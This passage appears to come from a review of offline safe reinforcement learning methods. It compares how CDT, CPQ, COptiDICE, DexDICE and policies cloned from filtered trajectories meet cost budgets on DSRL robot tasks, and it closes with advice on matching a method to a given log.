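Seo and colleagues rebuilt the 38 DSRL datasets for this problem, with ten safe and ten high-reward trajectories per task. DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 tasks. Cloning only the pairs above the safety cutoff met it on 19, but that filter removes single steps, and removing single steps also did badly in Haroon and Fleming's tests. A variant that penalises differences from the safe examples met the limit on 32 tasks but had a lower average reward than DexDICE in all three suites.

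They also tested DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. An operator recorded 114 episodes by joystick, ten of them deliberately cautious and ten aggressive. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the ten cautious episodes succeeded in eight trials, took 36 seconds and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time.

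Ten trials are too few to distinguish ten successes from eight, but the difference in speed is large. DexDICE also had one advantage in this comparison because it could use the other 104 recordings. A filter with labels for those recordings might have found more safe ones to clone.

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal version of the method will, with high probability, never visit unsafe states. The proof doesn't apply to the cloned policy, because that policy gives every action some probability. With only two safe examples, the method had trouble estimating what was safe.

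### Fifteen tasks with one budget each

Haroon and Fleming trained CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE on 15 DSRL tasks, using the true cost of every step, and compared them with policies cloned from filtered trajectories.

| Method | Safety information | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | cost of every step | 2 |
| CPQ | cost of every step | 4 |
| CDT | cost of every step | 5 |
| Cloning after a trajectory filter | from 50 yes-or-no labels to a label on every trajectory | 11–13 |

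CPQ met the cost budget on four tasks, but on three of them it kept costs low by giving up reward, which was near zero on Walker2d and Swimmer and far below zero on Ant. On the fourth, PointGoal1, it beat BC-Safe, with a reward of 18.7 against 10.4 and a slightly lower cost. COptiDICE met the budget only on HalfCheetah and CarGoal1.

CDT's results vary much more by task. The budget is 20 for the first three tasks below and 25 for the other two.

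| Task | Reward, CDT | Cost, CDT | Reward, BC-Safe | Cost, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 5 | 2,170 | 3 |
| Hopper | 1,457 | 14 | 365 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 162 | 23 | 119 | 37 |
| CarGoal1 | 26.1 | 37 | 10.1 | 9 |
| PointButton1 | 23.1 | 117 | 1.6 | 20 |

CDT did well on the running tasks, and on Hopper it got four times as much reward as BC-Safe with a lower safety cost. On all eight goal and button tasks, its safety cost was about 1.5 to nearly 5 times the limit. It still got much more reward than BC-Safe on those tasks, so someone who could tolerate the violations might prefer it.

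Haroon and Fleming tried to fix this by lowering the cost target, down to a fifth of the budget. This brought Swimmer and the harder circle task within budget, for a total of seven tasks, but made almost no difference on the goal and button tasks. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost was 38 with a target of 25 and 41 with a target of 5.

CDT seems to be conditioned on a combination of reward and cost that these datasets don't contain. BC-Safe learned from safe trajectories in the datasets, but few of those may have earned high reward through skill. Luck probably adds to the problem, because a policy conditioned on both high reward and low cost may copy episodes in which the robot happened to start with a clear path.

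On five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost budget of 10, CDT slightly exceeded the budget on four when its target cost was also 10. With a target of 2, it stayed within budget on all five and earned more reward than BC-Safe on each, including 399 against 160 on DroneRun. Counting tasks within budget therefore understates how good CDT is when its cost responds to the target.

### Why CDT looked better in 2023

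In the DSRL benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that CDT outperformed BC-Safe on most tasks. On their selection of 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks, CDT's average reward was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for BC-Safe, and its average cost was 1.01 times the budget. Much of the disagreement between these results and meeting the budget on five tasks out of 15 comes from the choice of tasks and the use of averages.

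CDT was already over budget on all eight goal and button tasks in 2023, with an average ratio of 1.42. The other seven tasks, in which robots push a box or run under a speed limit, averaged 0.55 and brought the overall average down to 1.01. Staying far below the speed limit with one robot doesn't make up for hitting hazards with another, so it is also useful to count the tasks on which each method met the budget. CDT did so on 6 of the 15 and BC-Safe on 13. The 2026 comparison has no pushing tasks, so goal and button tasks make up more than half of it.

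The budgets also differ. The benchmark averages over three budgets, which is equivalent to using a single budget of about 34, while Haroon and Fleming used 25 on the goal and button tasks. Their CDT policy for PointGoal1 had a cost of 37, or 1.47 times their budget. The benchmark's method would give 1.07, close to the 1.12 reported in 2023.

The budgets don't fully explain the difference between the two sets of results. On PointButton1, Haroon and Fleming's CDT cost of 117 is 3.4 by the benchmark's method, twice the 1.68 in the earlier results. The other button tasks show similar gaps. The two groups trained their models separately and may have given CDT different target rewards, which can change its behaviour considerably. CDT still exceeds the budget on the same eight tasks in both sets of results.

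### Training other learners on filtered data

Filtering and learning from rewards can also work together. In their decision-transformer paper, Liu and colleagues removed only the trajectories that exceeded the cost budget and earned more reward than those right at the budget, then trained ordinary offline learners without any safety information. On two running tasks, this cut the average cost of a plain decision transformer from 3.58 to 0.97 times the budget, with no loss of average reward. BCQ, a value-learning method, went from 4.20 to 0.85 but lost about a fifth of its reward. Unsafe trajectories with low rewards stayed in the data but did little harm, because these learners favour high-reward behaviour.

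Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on selections that had passed their purity test, which allowed at most 25% unsafe trajectories. Four tasks had selections that could pass at this limit. They trained CDT three times on each of three selections per task, and all 36 policies stayed within budget. Three of the 12 selections had passed by mistake, as between 25% and 34% of their trajectories were unsafe.

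CDT trained on the full data was already safe on two of the four tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Filtering was needed only on the other two, where it made a large difference to both cost and reward.

| Task | Full data, CDT: reward / cost | Filtered data, CDT: reward / cost | Filtered data, clone: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.1 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 8.5 / 8.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.2 / 36.8 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.5 / 8.8 |

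CDT became safe but lost about three quarters of its reward, leaving it with less reward than a policy simply cloned from the filtered data. For these tasks, a user who has already filtered the log gains little by replacing cloning with CDT.

CDT's relabelled examples need trajectories with a wide range of costs, so Haroon and Fleming had to leave them out when training on filtered data. To check whether leaving out these examples had made CDT safer, they also left them out when training on the full data. The costs on these two tasks rose to 52 and 47, so the improvement came from the filter.

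When the filter allowed up to 40% unsafe trajectories, CDT exceeded the budget on every navigation task for at least one of the three selections. It failed on ten of the 24 selections overall, and nine of those failures were on navigation tasks. On CarGoal1, its cost was 17 when 29% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, 19 at 32% and 36 at 36%. On PointGoal1, the selection that the filtering procedure chose gave a cost of 42, slightly worse than with no filter. A loose filter can leave in high-reward unsafe trajectories, which CDT then imitates.

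Filtering also can't fix a problem that the data didn't cause. In CarRun, a task with a cost budget of 10, a policy cloned from the whole log was safe, but CDT had a cost of 11.8. When CDT was trained on a selection with only 5% unsafe trajectories, one of three runs still exceeded the budget.

### Matching the method to the log

If meeting the cost budget matters more than reward, and danger depends on where obstacles happen to be, whole-trajectory filtering followed by cloning has the best record. The cloned policy is also easier to deploy because it needs only the current state. CDT needs its reward and cost after every step, which may be impossible if nobody can measure cost automatically.

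CDT is a better choice when the policy's behaviour largely determines cost, as with a speed limit or a fixed boundary, and the log covers a wide range of costs. It can then earn much more reward than a policy cloned from filtered data, and a user can change the budget without retraining. It is worth setting the target well below the real budget and testing whether the cost falls. If it doesn't, as on the goal tasks, a lower target won't make the policy safe.

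TraC suits a fully labelled log whose safe trajectories vary a lot in reward, and its best results so far are on simulated driving. DexDICE suits a log with a few trusted safe recordings whose behaviour is too cautious to copy, provided they share some behaviour with the fast ones. OSIL suits a log in which nearly all the behaviour is competent and only a few bad episodes are labelled.

None of these comparisons used a log in which accidents were rare. Filtering helps least with such a log, and counter-examples should in theory help most, but the log also contains few of them. If the shortcut caused a fall on 1% of trips instead of 10%, the delivery robot's log would contain only five falls, as many bad examples as in OSIL's weakest test.
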